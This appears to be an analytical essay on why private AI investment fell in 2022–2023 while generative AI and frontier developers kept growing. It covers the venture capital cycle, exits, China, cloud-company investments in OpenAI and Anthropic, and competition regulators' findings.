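In 2023 the total fell by only 8 percent because one small field grew about sevenfold. Kariuki's 2025 edition does not state what generative AI received in 2022 or 2023, but it gives enough to work out both. Generative AI companies raised $33.94 billion in 2024, which was 18.7 percent more than in 2023 and over 8.5 times as much as in 2022:

- 2023: $33.94 billion ÷ 1.187 = $28.6 billion
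- 2022: $33.94 billion ÷ 8.5 = $4.0 billion, or slightly less

Subtracting these from the totals gives the amount that all other AI companies received.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | $4.0 billion | $28.6 billion | about +615% |
| All other AI | $109.0 billion | $75.8 billion | −30% |
| Total | $113.0 billion | $104.3 billion | −8% |

Investment in the rest of the AI industry therefore fell more sharply in 2023 than total AI investment had in 2022. The 2024 edition has different figures but shows nearly the same decline. It reports $25.2 billion of investment in generative AI in 2023, nearly nine times the 2022 amount, which implies that investment in everything else fell by about 30 percent.

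American companies raised $22.5 billion for generative AI in 2023, compared with $0.7 billion for companies in the European Union and the United Kingdom and $0.65 billion for those in China. This difference explains why total AI investment grew in the United States while it shrank elsewhere. Investment in other American AI companies, which made up most of the country's AI industry, fell from roughly $53 billion to $45 billion, or about 15 percent.

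Some of the apparent shift to generative AI may be a change of vocabulary, because a start-up that would have called itself a "machine learning" company in 2021 had good reason to call itself a "generative AI" company in 2023. If so, investment in other AI companies fell by less than 30 percent, though by no less than the 8 percent fall in total investment.

The OECD data, which comes from a different database, also shows a jump, but one about half as large. Venture funding for generative AI rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023, and from about 2 percent of AI venture funding to 12 percent. Two databases with different methods both show growth of more than fivefold, so the surge was real even if its exact size is uncertain. Most of it came from a few large rounds raised by frontier developers.

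### Acquisitions and the wider venture market

Spending on acquisitions of AI companies also fell, from $175.4 billion in 2021 to $121.4 billion in 2022 and $82.3 billion in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's latest figures. Generative AI slowed the fall in private investment in 2023 but not the fall in acquisitions, which dropped 31 percent in 2022 and 32 percent in 2023. Acquisitions had also grown faster than private investment in 2021, when they more than quadrupled from $39.8 billion. In 2023 they were still about twice as high as in 2020.

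Whether AI fared better or worse than other start-ups is harder to say. In the OECD's data, AI venture funding fell from $257.3 billion in 2021 to $123.6 billion in 2023, a drop of 52 percent. This is much deeper than the 28 percent fall in Quid's private series, probably because the OECD starts from a higher peak and counts a smaller generative AI boom. For all venture funding, the OECD gives $427.1 billion in 2025 and says this was about 47 percent below the 2021 peak. The peak was therefore about $806 billion, and AI's share of it was

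$257.3 billion ÷ $806 billion = 32 percent.

AI's share of venture funding was 30 percent in 2022. Its long rise stopped that year, the first of the downturn, as AI funding fell slightly faster than venture funding as a whole. By 2025 the share had doubled to 61 percent.

For 2023, the OECD reports venture funding for AI but not the total. AI's share was higher than in 2022 only if total venture funding was below about $412 billion, roughly half the 2021 peak. If the total was close to its 2025 level of $427 billion, AI's share would have been 29 percent. On this evidence, investors seem to have cut AI funding in about the same proportion as other venture funding, at least until generative AI became a large part of the total.

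According to the OECD, AI received almost the same amount of venture funding in 2025 ($258.7 billion) as in 2021 ($257.3 billion). Its share of the total doubled because funding for everything else fell from about $549 billion to $168 billion.

### How deep and how long

By Quid's measure, private AI investment fell by 28 percent between 2021 and 2023, or 36 percent after inflation. The decline in 2023 alone was 8 percent, or about 11 percent after inflation. Even at its 2023 low, investment was 41 percent higher than in 2020, or 20 percent higher after inflation.

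The fall in investment in 2022 roughly reversed the excess of 2021. The fall in 2023 was much smaller in percentage terms, but it took investment well below the level that modest growth since 2020 would have produced. If investment had kept growing from 2020 at that year's rate of 27 percent, the slowest in the series before the peak, it would have reached about $119 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023. Actual investment was $113 billion in 2022 and $104 billion in 2023.

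Investment took three years to pass its 2021 level, or four years when adjusted for inflation. The OECD's venture capital series recovered more slowly: it only just regained its 2021 level in 2025, and was still well below it when adjusted for inflation.

The downturn was deeper and longer for AI companies outside generative AI. Generative AI received under $1 billion in 2019, and if it received no more than $4 billion in 2021, all other AI companies raised at least $141 billion that year. They raised $76 billion in 2023, so their funding fell by nearly half in two years, and by more than half after inflation. In 2025 they raised $174 billion by Quid's current labels, which is about what they raised in 2021 after adjusting for inflation.

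## Why funding fell: the venture capital cycle

AI funding fell in 2022 mostly because venture funding of every kind fell. American start-ups with no connection to AI raised 30 percent less than in 2021, and American AI start-ups raised 32 percent less. The decline began with changes in interest rates and share prices, which both affect what a start-up is worth to an investor. Share prices also affect when the investor can sell.

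The table shows the downturn in the American market, which has the best records. The last three rows come from the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2024), a quarterly survey of the industry.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate, end of year | 0.1% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Nasdaq Composite share index, change over the year | +21% | −33% | +43% |
| Value of venture-backed exits | $796.8 billion | $78.6 billion | $61.5 billion |
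| Money that venture funds raised | $169.2 billion | $172.8 billion | $66.9 billion |
| Money that start-ups raised | $348.0 billion | $242.2 billion | $170.6 billion |

The dates don't quite fit the simplest account, in which each fall in the table causes the one listed below it. Start-ups raised $106 billion less in 2022 than in 2021, while venture funds were still collecting record sums, and start-up funding kept falling in 2023, when share prices had largely recovered.

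### Interest rates and distant exits

A venture investor pays now for a share of a sale or listing that usually comes seven to ten years later, according to Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021), in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a review of the research. What the investor should pay depends on the expected price at exit, the length of the wait and the yearly return the investor requires:

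present value = exit value / (1 + r)^T

A start-up's value today is its expected price at exit divided by (1 + r)^T, where r is the required yearly return and T is the number of years until the exit. Suppose investors expect a start-up to sell for $1 billion in eight years. If they require 10 percent a year, the company is worth $1 billion ÷ 1.10^8 = $467 million today. If they require 15 percent, it is worth $327 million. The higher required return lowers the company's value by 30 percent, even if nothing about the company changes.

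A rise in the required return lowers a company's value more when its exit is further away. A rise that takes 20 percent off the value of a company five years from its exit takes 41 percent off the value of one twelve years away. AI companies that need a decade of research before they can sell much, such as developers of driverless cars, are among the most exposed.

The return investors require depends partly on what they can earn safely elsewhere, which was almost nothing for most of the years after the 2008 financial crisis. The federal funds rate, which the US Federal Reserve uses to steer other interest rates, averaged 0.51 percent from January 2009 to February 2022. In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began raising it to bring down inflation, and by the end of 2023 it had reached 5.33 percent.

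Interest rates alone would justify a rise in r of less than five percentage points. The federal funds rate applies to overnight loans, and an investor who must wait eight years would be more likely to compare a start-up with a long-term bond. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5 percent at the end of 2021 to 3.9 percent at the end of 2023. Adding those 2.4 points to a required return of 10 percent lowers the value of the example company by 16 percent, from $467 million to $393 million.

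Actual valuations fell much further. The median valuation of American venture-growth companies (Series E or later) dropped by 47.5 percent in 2023, according to PitchBook's *2023 Annual US VC Valuations Report*. These companies are the closest to an exit, so a higher r should have lowered their valuations the least. The median may overstate the drop, because it covers only companies that raised money that year, and many of the stronger ones chose not to. Even so, investors must also have expected lower prices at exit and longer waits. If they now expect the example company to sell for $600 million in ten years, and require 12.4 percent a year, it is worth $186 million, 60 percent less than at the start.

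### How exits dried up

Share prices began to fall before the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, because investors expected the increases. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, peaked in November 2021 and lost a third of its value in 2022. Investors also paid less for young companies relative to their revenue. PitchBook and NVCA report that the median valuation of recently listed companies that had once had venture backing fell from about 13 times annual sales in 2020 and 2021 to less than 8 times from 2022 onward.

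New listings on American stock exchanges fell from a record 1,033 in 2021 to 181 in 2022. The 2021 count includes several hundred shell companies created to merge with a start-up. The total value of venture-backed exits fell by 90 percent in 2022, but their number fell by only 30 percent, from 1,990 to 1,401. The average exit shrank from about $400 million to $56 million. Small companies could still find a buyer, while large ones mostly stayed private.

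Many large start-ups had raised money in 2021 at valuations that the stock market would no longer support, and their owners preferred to wait rather than list at a lower price. The grocery delivery company Instacart did list in September 2023, at about $10 billion, after private investors had valued it at $39 billion in 2021. Its shares then did poorly, which gave other start-ups no encouragement to list.

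Selling start-ups to other companies was not easy either. Competition regulators had become more willing to block large acquisitions, and in December 2023 the software company Adobe abandoned its planned $20 billion purchase of Figma, a design start-up. Private equity firms, which borrow much of what they pay, faced higher interest costs. They bought 48 venture-backed companies in the last quarter of 2023, for a total of $800 million.

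The stock market's recovery in 2023 did little for start-ups, because the largest technology companies accounted for much of it. Only eight venture-backed companies went public in the last quarter of that year, and more than 700 private American companies worth over $1 billion each were still waiting for an exit.

### What limited partners did

By early 2024, venture funds' payments to limited partners had shrunk along with exits, Fortune (2024) reported from PitchBook data. Payments also fell in earlier downturns. The finance researcher David Robinson found that funds' payments to investors rise and fall with share prices more than their calls for new money do. He also found that venture funds' cash flows and performance follow the stock market more closely than those of buyout funds.

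Falling share prices also push institutions over their own limits on venture investment. An endowment of $10 billion might have 10 percent of its money, or $1 billion, in venture funds. If its other holdings lose a fifth of their value, they fall from $9 billion to $7.2 billion. Venture funds revalue their companies slowly, so the venture stake is still listed at $1 billion, which is now 12 percent of the total. An endowment with a 10 percent limit then has to cut back on new commitments to venture funds, even if its view of venture capital hasn't changed.

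Venture funds raised 61 percent less in 2023, mainly because of these limits and the lack of cash from exits, according to TrueBridge's *State of Venture Capital*, a yearly review by a firm that invests in venture funds. The number of new American funds fell from 1,340 to 474. Limited partners gave three quarters of the money to established managers, but even these managers had trouble, and only 12 funds of $1 billion or more finished raising money, down 60 percent from 2022.

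This reaction came a year late. NVCA's *Exit activity and late-stage dealmaking decline* (2023) reported record fundraising in 2022 alongside the collapse in exits. Raising a fund takes many months, so the 2022 total probably includes a good deal of money that institutions decided to commit during the boom. The delay was similar in Europe, where venture funds raised €33.3 billion in 2021, €28.2 billion in 2022 and €16.2 billion in 2023, according to PitchBook figures in Delano, a Luxembourg business magazine.

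American fundraising has not recovered since. Venture funds raised $66.1 billion in 2025, TrueBridge reports, the lowest annual total in over a decade.

### Tiger Global, SoftBank and the missing large rounds

If new commitments to venture funds held up in 2022, something else must have cut start-up funding that year. PitchBook and NVCA's figures suggest that the decline came from investors outside the venture industry, such as hedge funds, mutual funds, private equity firms and corporations. The table separates rounds that included at least one of these investors from rounds that included none.

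| American venture rounds | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Change, 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an outside investor | $285.7 billion | $184.4 billion | $119.6 billion | −58% |
| Without one | $62.3 billion | $57.8 billion | $51.0 billion | −18% |

Rounds that included an investor from outside venture capital account for 94 percent of the decline. That figure overstates how much these investors themselves withdrew, because the totals for those rounds also include money from venture funds. Outside investors also prefer large rounds, which would have shrunk anyway as valuations fell. But the timing is consistent with their withdrawal having contributed to the decline. The fall in share prices immediately affected crossover investors such as hedge funds, which can change plans without waiting for a ten-year fund to end. In 2023 crossover investors took part in 1,046 rounds, half as many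 as the year before.

Tiger Global, a New York investment firm that runs hedge funds and venture funds, was the most prominent case. It backed more than 300 private companies in 2021, often after only a few days' study. They included AI companies such as DataRobot, which sells software for building machine learning models. In 2022 its main hedge fund lost more than half its value, and the firm nearly stopped making large new investments. It had raised $12.7 billion for a venture fund early that year, but raised only $2.2 billion of the $6 billion it sought for the next one.

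SoftBank's withdrawal was just as abrupt. Its Vision Funds invested about $44 billion in the year to March 2022 and about $3 billion the following year. In May 2022, after the funds reported a record annual loss, SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, said the company would go on the defensive. Neither firm invested only in AI, and no public data series shows how much of the decline in AI funding came from their withdrawal. But both had specialized in megarounds, and the drop in the number of megarounds probably explains most of the decline in AI funding in 2022.

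Venture funds also invested more slowly, although they had plenty of money. Uninvested commitments to funds in the United States reached a record $302.8 billion in 2023, with more than two thirds of it in funds from 2021 and 2022. Founders Fund split a fund of about $1.8 billion in two so that it could invest the second half later. Start-ups waited as well, and those that could live on the money they had raised in 2021 had good reason not to sell shares at the lower prices of 2023. According to PitchBook, companies at Series D or later that raised money in 2023 had gone a median of 1.78 years since their previous round, the longest gap in over a decade.

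### Research on earlier cycles

Economists have studied whether money only follows good start-ups or also affects them. In *Money chasing deals?* (2000), Gompers and Lerner examined more than 4,000 financings of American start-ups between 1987 and 1995. They found that doubling the money flowing into venture funds raised the valuations of new investments by 7 to 21 percent, after allowing for stock prices and the companies' characteristics.

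Money and valuations might rise together simply because start-ups have become more promising. Gompers and Lerner therefore also looked at the money flowing into buyout funds, which buy mature companies. Pension funds tend to increase their investments in both kinds of fund at once, but a good year for new inventions gives them no particular reason to put more into buyouts. Gompers and Lerner still found that more money raised start-up valuations. Companies that sold shares at these higher prices were no more likely to succeed.

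American venture funds raised 82 percent more in 2021 than in 2020. By Gompers and Lerner's estimate, that increase would have raised valuations by roughly 6 to 18 percent. Some of the record AI investment of 2021 therefore went toward paying more for the same share of a company, although the companies still received the extra cash. Some of the later decline in investment reversed this price increase. The estimate does not cover crossover investors or low interest rates, and it is too small to explain the boom without them.

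The supply of money could also change which companies get funded. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004 through the end of 2010. They measured how hot the market was by counting how many other start-ups received first funding in the same quarter, then compared companies from a fairly quiet quarter, at the 25th percentile of activity, with companies from a busy one, at the 75th. Companies from the busy quarter had a 35 percent chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20 percent for those from the quiet quarter. But among the companies that eventually listed, those from the busy quarter were worth $54 million more at listing, against a median of $151 million. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

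Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors take bigger risks when money is plentiful, partly because they expect others to pay for the next round. Carelessness alone would not explain the pattern, because it should have made the successes worse too. The pattern held when they compared investments by the same venture firm in quiet and busy quarters, and when they used buyout funds to isolate the effect of money, much as Gompers and Lerner had. The larger successes went mainly to experienced firms. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues had earlier found, in *Venture Capital Investment Cycles* (2005), that firms with the most experience in an industry also increase their investments most when the stock market favors that industry, with little harm to their results.

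If this pattern holds, the AI companies that first raised money in 2021 should include many failures and a few exceptionally valuable businesses. Many bankruptcies among them would therefore be weak evidence that investors chose badly. Anthropic, which raised its first round in May 2021 and is now worth more than $1 trillion, fits the pattern. But it is only one company, and most of the money in that round came from wealthy individuals, who may behave differently from venture funds.

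*How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (2020), by Howell, Lerner and colleagues, examines how downturns affect technology. They matched venture deals to 2.68 million American patents from 1976 to 2017 and compared recessions with normal times. In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by 30 percent and the money invested in them fell by 39 percent. The number of late-stage deals did not measurably change.

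Patents from venture-backed companies were also less likely to be highly cited in recessions. They were twice as likely as other patents to be among the most cited 1 percent, down from 2.5 times as likely in normal times. Young companies accounted for the whole decline. Howell and colleagues found no decline when they followed the same companies from good times into bad, so it probably came from venture firms choosing safer start-ups. The researchers think the firms do this to save cash for companies they already own and because they expect trouble raising their next fund. That would also explain why so much money sat unused in 2023.

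They found that start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession showed no comparable fall in the quality of their patents. Many AI companies were in that position at the start of 2022, after the best fundraising year on record. A company could use money from its 2021 round to continue research for a year or two after investors had stopped making large investments.

In other respects, the recent downturn does not match this research well. The United States had no official recession in 2022 or 2023, and large late-stage rounds fell first and furthest, while small AI start-ups kept raising money. A likely reason is that the earlier recessions mainly made venture firms cautious about new companies, whereas in 2022 higher interest rates and the loss of exits hurt the companies closest to going public. Investors also put far more money into generative AI in 2023, although it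 was new and unprofitable, instead of retreating to safe businesses.

### Disappointment with AI

If investors had lost faith specifically in AI, AI companies would have lost a larger share of their funding than other start-ups did. Data from PitchBook and NVCA allows this comparison for the United States.

| American venture funding | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Change, 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
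| Generative AI | $8.9 billion | $4.1 billion | $23.9 billion | +169% |
| Other AI | $71.3 billion | $50.3 billion | $38.7 billion | −46% |
| All other start-ups | $267.8 billion | $187.8 billion | $108.0 billion | −60% |

In 2022 funding fell by 29 percent for AI companies outside generative AI and by 30 percent for start-ups outside AI. AI companies as a whole raised $54.4 billion that year, $1.8 billion less than if their funding had fallen at the same rate as that of start-ups outside AI. That difference is about 7 percent of the decline in AI funding, so at most a small part of the decline was specific to AI. In 2023 AI companies did better than other start-ups, even excluding generative AI.

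Relabeling companies as AI businesses could have inflated the 2023 figures, but it matters less for 2022 because ChatGPT was released only at the end of November. The OECD's worldwide data also show that AI funding fell only slightly faster than other venture funding in 2022.

Evidence from AI's customers is mixed. Stanford HAI's AI Index Report 2023 found that the share of American job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from 1.7 percent in 2021 to 1.9 percent in 2022, which is evidence against a general loss of interest. But in surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of companies using AI had stayed between 50 and 60 percent for several years. This slower growth gave investors who had paid for rapid adoption some reason to be disappointed.

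Self-driving vehicles provide the strongest evidence that disappointment with the technology contributed to the fall in funding. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off. The decision reflects a judgment about the technology more than the state of the venture market, because the two companies were carmakers, not venture funds waiting for an exit. Embark, a developer of self-driving trucks, listed in 2021 at a valuation of about $5 billion and sold itself in 2023 for $71 million.

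Self-driving companies raised about $4.2 billion a year in 2018 and 2019 and $1.34 billion in 2022. They account for less than a tenth of the worldwide fall in AI investment in 2022 if their 2021 funding was still at the earlier level, and about a third if it had grown as fast as AI investment overall. Higher interest rates also caused some of the drop in self-driving funding, because they most affect companies whose profits are far off.

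A shakeout in such a field would not be unusual even in a calm market. Janeway and colleagues describe research on 46 new products, from cars to penicillin, in which a wave of closures followed a rush of new companies, all before there was a formal venture capital industry. Companies tried competing designs, and most closed once it became clear which worked. Driverless cars may well have gone through such a shakeout while the rest of AI was in an ordinary venture slump.

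### China

The explanation for the American decline fits China less well. AI investment fell steeply in both countries in 2022, so a common cause is plausible for that year. In 2023, however, it kept falling only in China. The boom in generative AI explains only part of this difference. Outside generative AI, investment fell in both countries in 2023, but far more steeply in China, where companies raised close to half as much as the year before.

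China's central bank cut its main lending rates in both years, so domestic interest rates cannot have caused the decline in funding. American rates could still have affected it through venture funds that raise money in dollars and companies that planned to list in New York.

China's government did more to close off exits. In November 2020 regulators halted the listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was to begin. In April 2021 they fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York at the end of June 2021, and within days regulators had opened an investigation and ordered app stores to remove its app. New rules then required companies with data on more than a million users to pass a security review before listing abroad. Investors in Chinese AI companies now had to consider that the state might forbid a listing or damage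 the company just after it.

In October 2019 the United States limited sales of its technology to SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese companies that worked on facial recognition. In December 2021 it barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, and in October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI. These limits took effect in 2025.

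A withdrawal of American money could not by itself have caused a decline of about two thirds in two years. American investors supplied only 10 percent of AI venture funding in China in 2020, according to the OECD. That figure may be too low, because money from a Chinese venture firm counts as Chinese even if it came from American pension funds. But the true share would have to be several times larger to explain the decline. The chip restrictions may have mattered more, since they made it harder for any Chinese company to train large models. They may also have pushed money toward Chinese chip makers, whose funding seems to have grown in 2022.

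Separating these causes would require quarterly data comparing Chinese AI companies with other Chinese start-ups, and companies that had American investors with companies that did not. The crackdown and a weak economy should have reduced funding about as much for start-ups outside AI, while the chip restrictions should have hurt AI companies more, mainly after October 2022. Quid's annual totals don't allow these comparisons, and they don't separate out the effect of the Covid lockdowns that shut Shanghai and other cities in 2022. The timing and the small American share suggest that conditions inside China mattered more than American policy, though facial recognition, which American sanctions hit directly, may be an exception.

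## How frontier developers kept growing while funding fell

The downturn had no clear effect on the most advanced AI models. From 2020 to 2024, their developers increased training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, by a factor of four to five each year. Most of the money for this came from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which did not need venture funding. Some also came from a cryptocurrency fortune that collapsed seven months after the investment.

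### The record of training compute

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* checked how well a constant growth rate would have predicted the size of the largest models. It started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and projected fourfold and fivefold annual growth. The last row of the table extends the same projection to xAI's Grok 4, which a later Epoch AI summary lists as the largest known training run.

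| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Projected at 4 times a year | Projected at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 |

All three later models fall between the two projections. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3 and used about 67 times as much compute, which is growth of about 4.5 times a year. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, also lies close to the trend.

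Epoch AI also looked for changes in the growth rate. Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release, it found that growth slowed once, to about 4.2 times a year, around 2018, long before the downturn. But the data cannot rule out a mild slowdown in 2022 or 2023. For a wider group of notable models released after February 2022, the estimated growth is 4.4 times a year, with a 90 percent range from 1.5 to 11.8.

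Developers also raise money long before they release the models it pays for. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it relied on money that Microsoft had promised in 2019 and 2021. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 during the downturn is therefore weak evidence of whether a lack of funding slows progress. The models of 2024 and 2025 are a better test, because developers trained them with money they had raised in 2022 and later.

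Growth in the largest training runs paused in 2024. Public estimates for that year show no model trained with clearly more compute than Gemini Ultra, and Meta's largest, Llama 3.1, took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train. A shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report. By mid-2025, Grok 4 had returned record training compute to its earlier trend. But Grok 4 doesn't clearly show that developers could keep growing while funding fell, because xAI raised most of its money after AI funding had begun to recover.

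Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, it would have risen almost sixfold between 2021 and 2023, while total private AI investment fell by 28 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), better chips contributed to the growth in compute, but most of it came from higher spending.

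### Microsoft's investments in OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later sued it and Microsoft, and the court documents give an unusually detailed account of how OpenAI raised its money. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the filings show that OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud in 2016, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft won OpenAI over that year with a similar offer. But in 2017, when OpenAI asked for far more computing to train a system for the video game Dota 2, Microsoft refused because of the cost.

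Microsoft changed its mind because of Google's progress. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve a $1 billion investment. According to GeekWire, Scott warned that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, preferred that the company build its own models.

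The table combines those filings with the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

| Date | Amount | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | OpenAI would use only Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft received a commercial license, a capped share of profits and an effective veto over major decisions. |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | OpenAI gained some rights to sell its technology itself. The companies did not disclose the deal until January 2023. |
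| January 2023 | $10 billion | Microsoft would build a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI would have to buy their capacity. The agreement runs for about eight years. |

Microsoft was already preparing its $10 billion investment in OpenAI in April 2022, according to testimony that GeekWire reported. That was one month after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and seven months before ChatGPT came out. Negotiations started that summer, while venture investors were cutting back almost everywhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify the investment, according to a deposition by Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive.

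Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came as computing. The 2019 deal included so many credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, that OpenAI could train models there "practically for free", The Information reported. By November 2023, Microsoft had transferred only a fraction of its later $10 billion investment in cash, and a significant part of that investment consisted of cloud purchases in installments, according to *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023). Credits have continued to cover much of the cost of training, while OpenAI has paid mostly cash for the computing that serves its users, according to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*.

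These arrangements make annual funding totals a poor guide to what OpenAI could spend in a given year. If Quid counted the whole $10 billion in 2023, the deal makes up about 35 percent of that year's generative AI investment, though OpenAI received the money over a longer period. The secret 2021 deal, by contrast, gave OpenAI resources for 2021 and 2022 that outsiders could not have included in those years' totals at the time.

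### Anthropic, FTX and the cloud companies

Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022, when it had about 40 employees, and planned to spend the money on large-scale infrastructure for experiments. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part. About $500 million came from FTX and its affiliates. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers.

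Anthropic kept the money FTX had invested. In 2024, the managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold its Anthropic shares to other investors for about $1.3 billion, which went toward repaying FTX's creditors. Anthropic had been lucky with its timing. FTX had grown rich in the same period of low interest rates that lifted venture funding, and by the end of 2022 FTX could no longer have made the investment.

Anthropic then raised money from Google and Amazon. Google invested $550 million in early 2023 and agreed in October to add up to $2 billion. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion. Both received shares without voting rights. According to press reports that the FTC staff collected, Anthropic committed in return to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years and at least $3 billion on Google's, more than Google had agreed to invest.

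Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and the billionaires Bill Gates, Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt. Together with the OpenAI and Anthropic deals, this brings the total that investors promised in 2023 to $17.9 billion. Microsoft, Google and Amazon promised at least $16.6 billion of that, or 93 percent, so ordinary venture funds contributed little.

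### Google and Meta

Google and Meta trained their models with their own money. The profit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell from $76 billion in 2021 to $60 billion in 2022, which was still far more than any training run cost. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train Google DeepMind's largest models had grown about fivefold a year since 2012, and that Gemini Ultra fit this trend.

Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022, and in November it laid off 11,000 people. A start-up whose valuation fell that far would have struggled to raise money, but Meta funded itself from advertising. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also controlled most of the votes, so unhappy shareholders could not force a change of plan. Meta's capital expenditure rose from $19 billion in 2021 to $32 billion in 2022, partly for AI. In February 2023 it released LLaMA, the first of a series of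 language models that others could download.

### Investment paid in cloud computing

When a cloud company buys shares in a developer, it usually requires the developer to spend much of the money on its servers. The FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion and the developer spends all of it on the investor's cloud services, which cost the investor $600 million to provide. The investor gets its $1 billion back as revenue, so the net cost of its stake is $600 million.

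The bargain is that good for the investor only if the servers would otherwise sit idle. If other customers would have paid full price for them, the investor gives up $1 billion in sales and saves nothing. By 2022 Microsoft had little capacity to spare. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that it could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so its own AI teams had to go without one.

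A cloud company also earns money from such a deal sooner than a venture fund would. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) lists three sources of income that Microsoft had from OpenAI: payments for Azure, a share of profits and the return on its stake. In 2019 Hood expected Azure revenue to be worth far more than any capped return on the shares. The collapse in exits in 2022 was therefore a much smaller problem for Microsoft than for venture funds. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship by 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

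Even if the developer fails, the investor keeps the data centers. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it would at least recover its capital expenditure by reselling the capacity or using it itself. The company also learns what frontier developers will need and gains a demanding customer for the chips it designs.

The developer gets computing power long before it has the revenue to pay for it. The FTC staff found that some of the discounts were much larger than those the cloud companies advertised. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and said in 2020 that it was one of the five largest publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world. Access to computing power mattered even more in 2023, when AI chips were scarce. One cloud company wrote that year that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Other developers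 reported waiting several months, so even a start-up with plenty of cash could be unable to train a large model.

In return, the developer gives up part of its future income and some of its independence. OpenAI agreed to pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. Those payments could have totaled $135 billion through 2030 if the companies had not changed the terms, according to Muppidi and Holmes in *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*. OpenAI also granted Microsoft an exclusive license to most of its technology. Nadella said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

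The FTC staff found that some cloud companies could also see their partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue, even though these cloud companies were developing competing models. One planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Switching providers is also costly for a developer that has built its systems around one company's chips and software. Anthropic probably kept more freedom than OpenAI because two rival cloud companies had invested in it, and neither could easily demand exclusivity.

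### What competition authorities found

The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019 but did not control the company. British law can treat gaining either material influence or control as a merger. By 2025 the CMA had run out of time to challenge the influence Microsoft gained in 2019, so it could act only if that influence had since become control.

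The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within five days. During those days, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the rest of OpenAI's staff. The case weakened in January 2025, when Microsoft let OpenAI get more of its computing from other companies. The CMA gave this change particular weight, which implies that OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's cloud had been a serious source of power for Microsoft. The CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition.

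Anthropic's investors had an easier time with the CMA, Britain's competition regulator. It did not believe that Google had gained even material influence over Anthropic, according to its *Summary of phase 1 decision*. It did not examine Amazon's investment in depth because Anthropic's British revenue and the two companies' combined market share were too small, according to ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance*. In the United States, FTC staff took no position on whether any of the deals broke the law, but they warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled workers.

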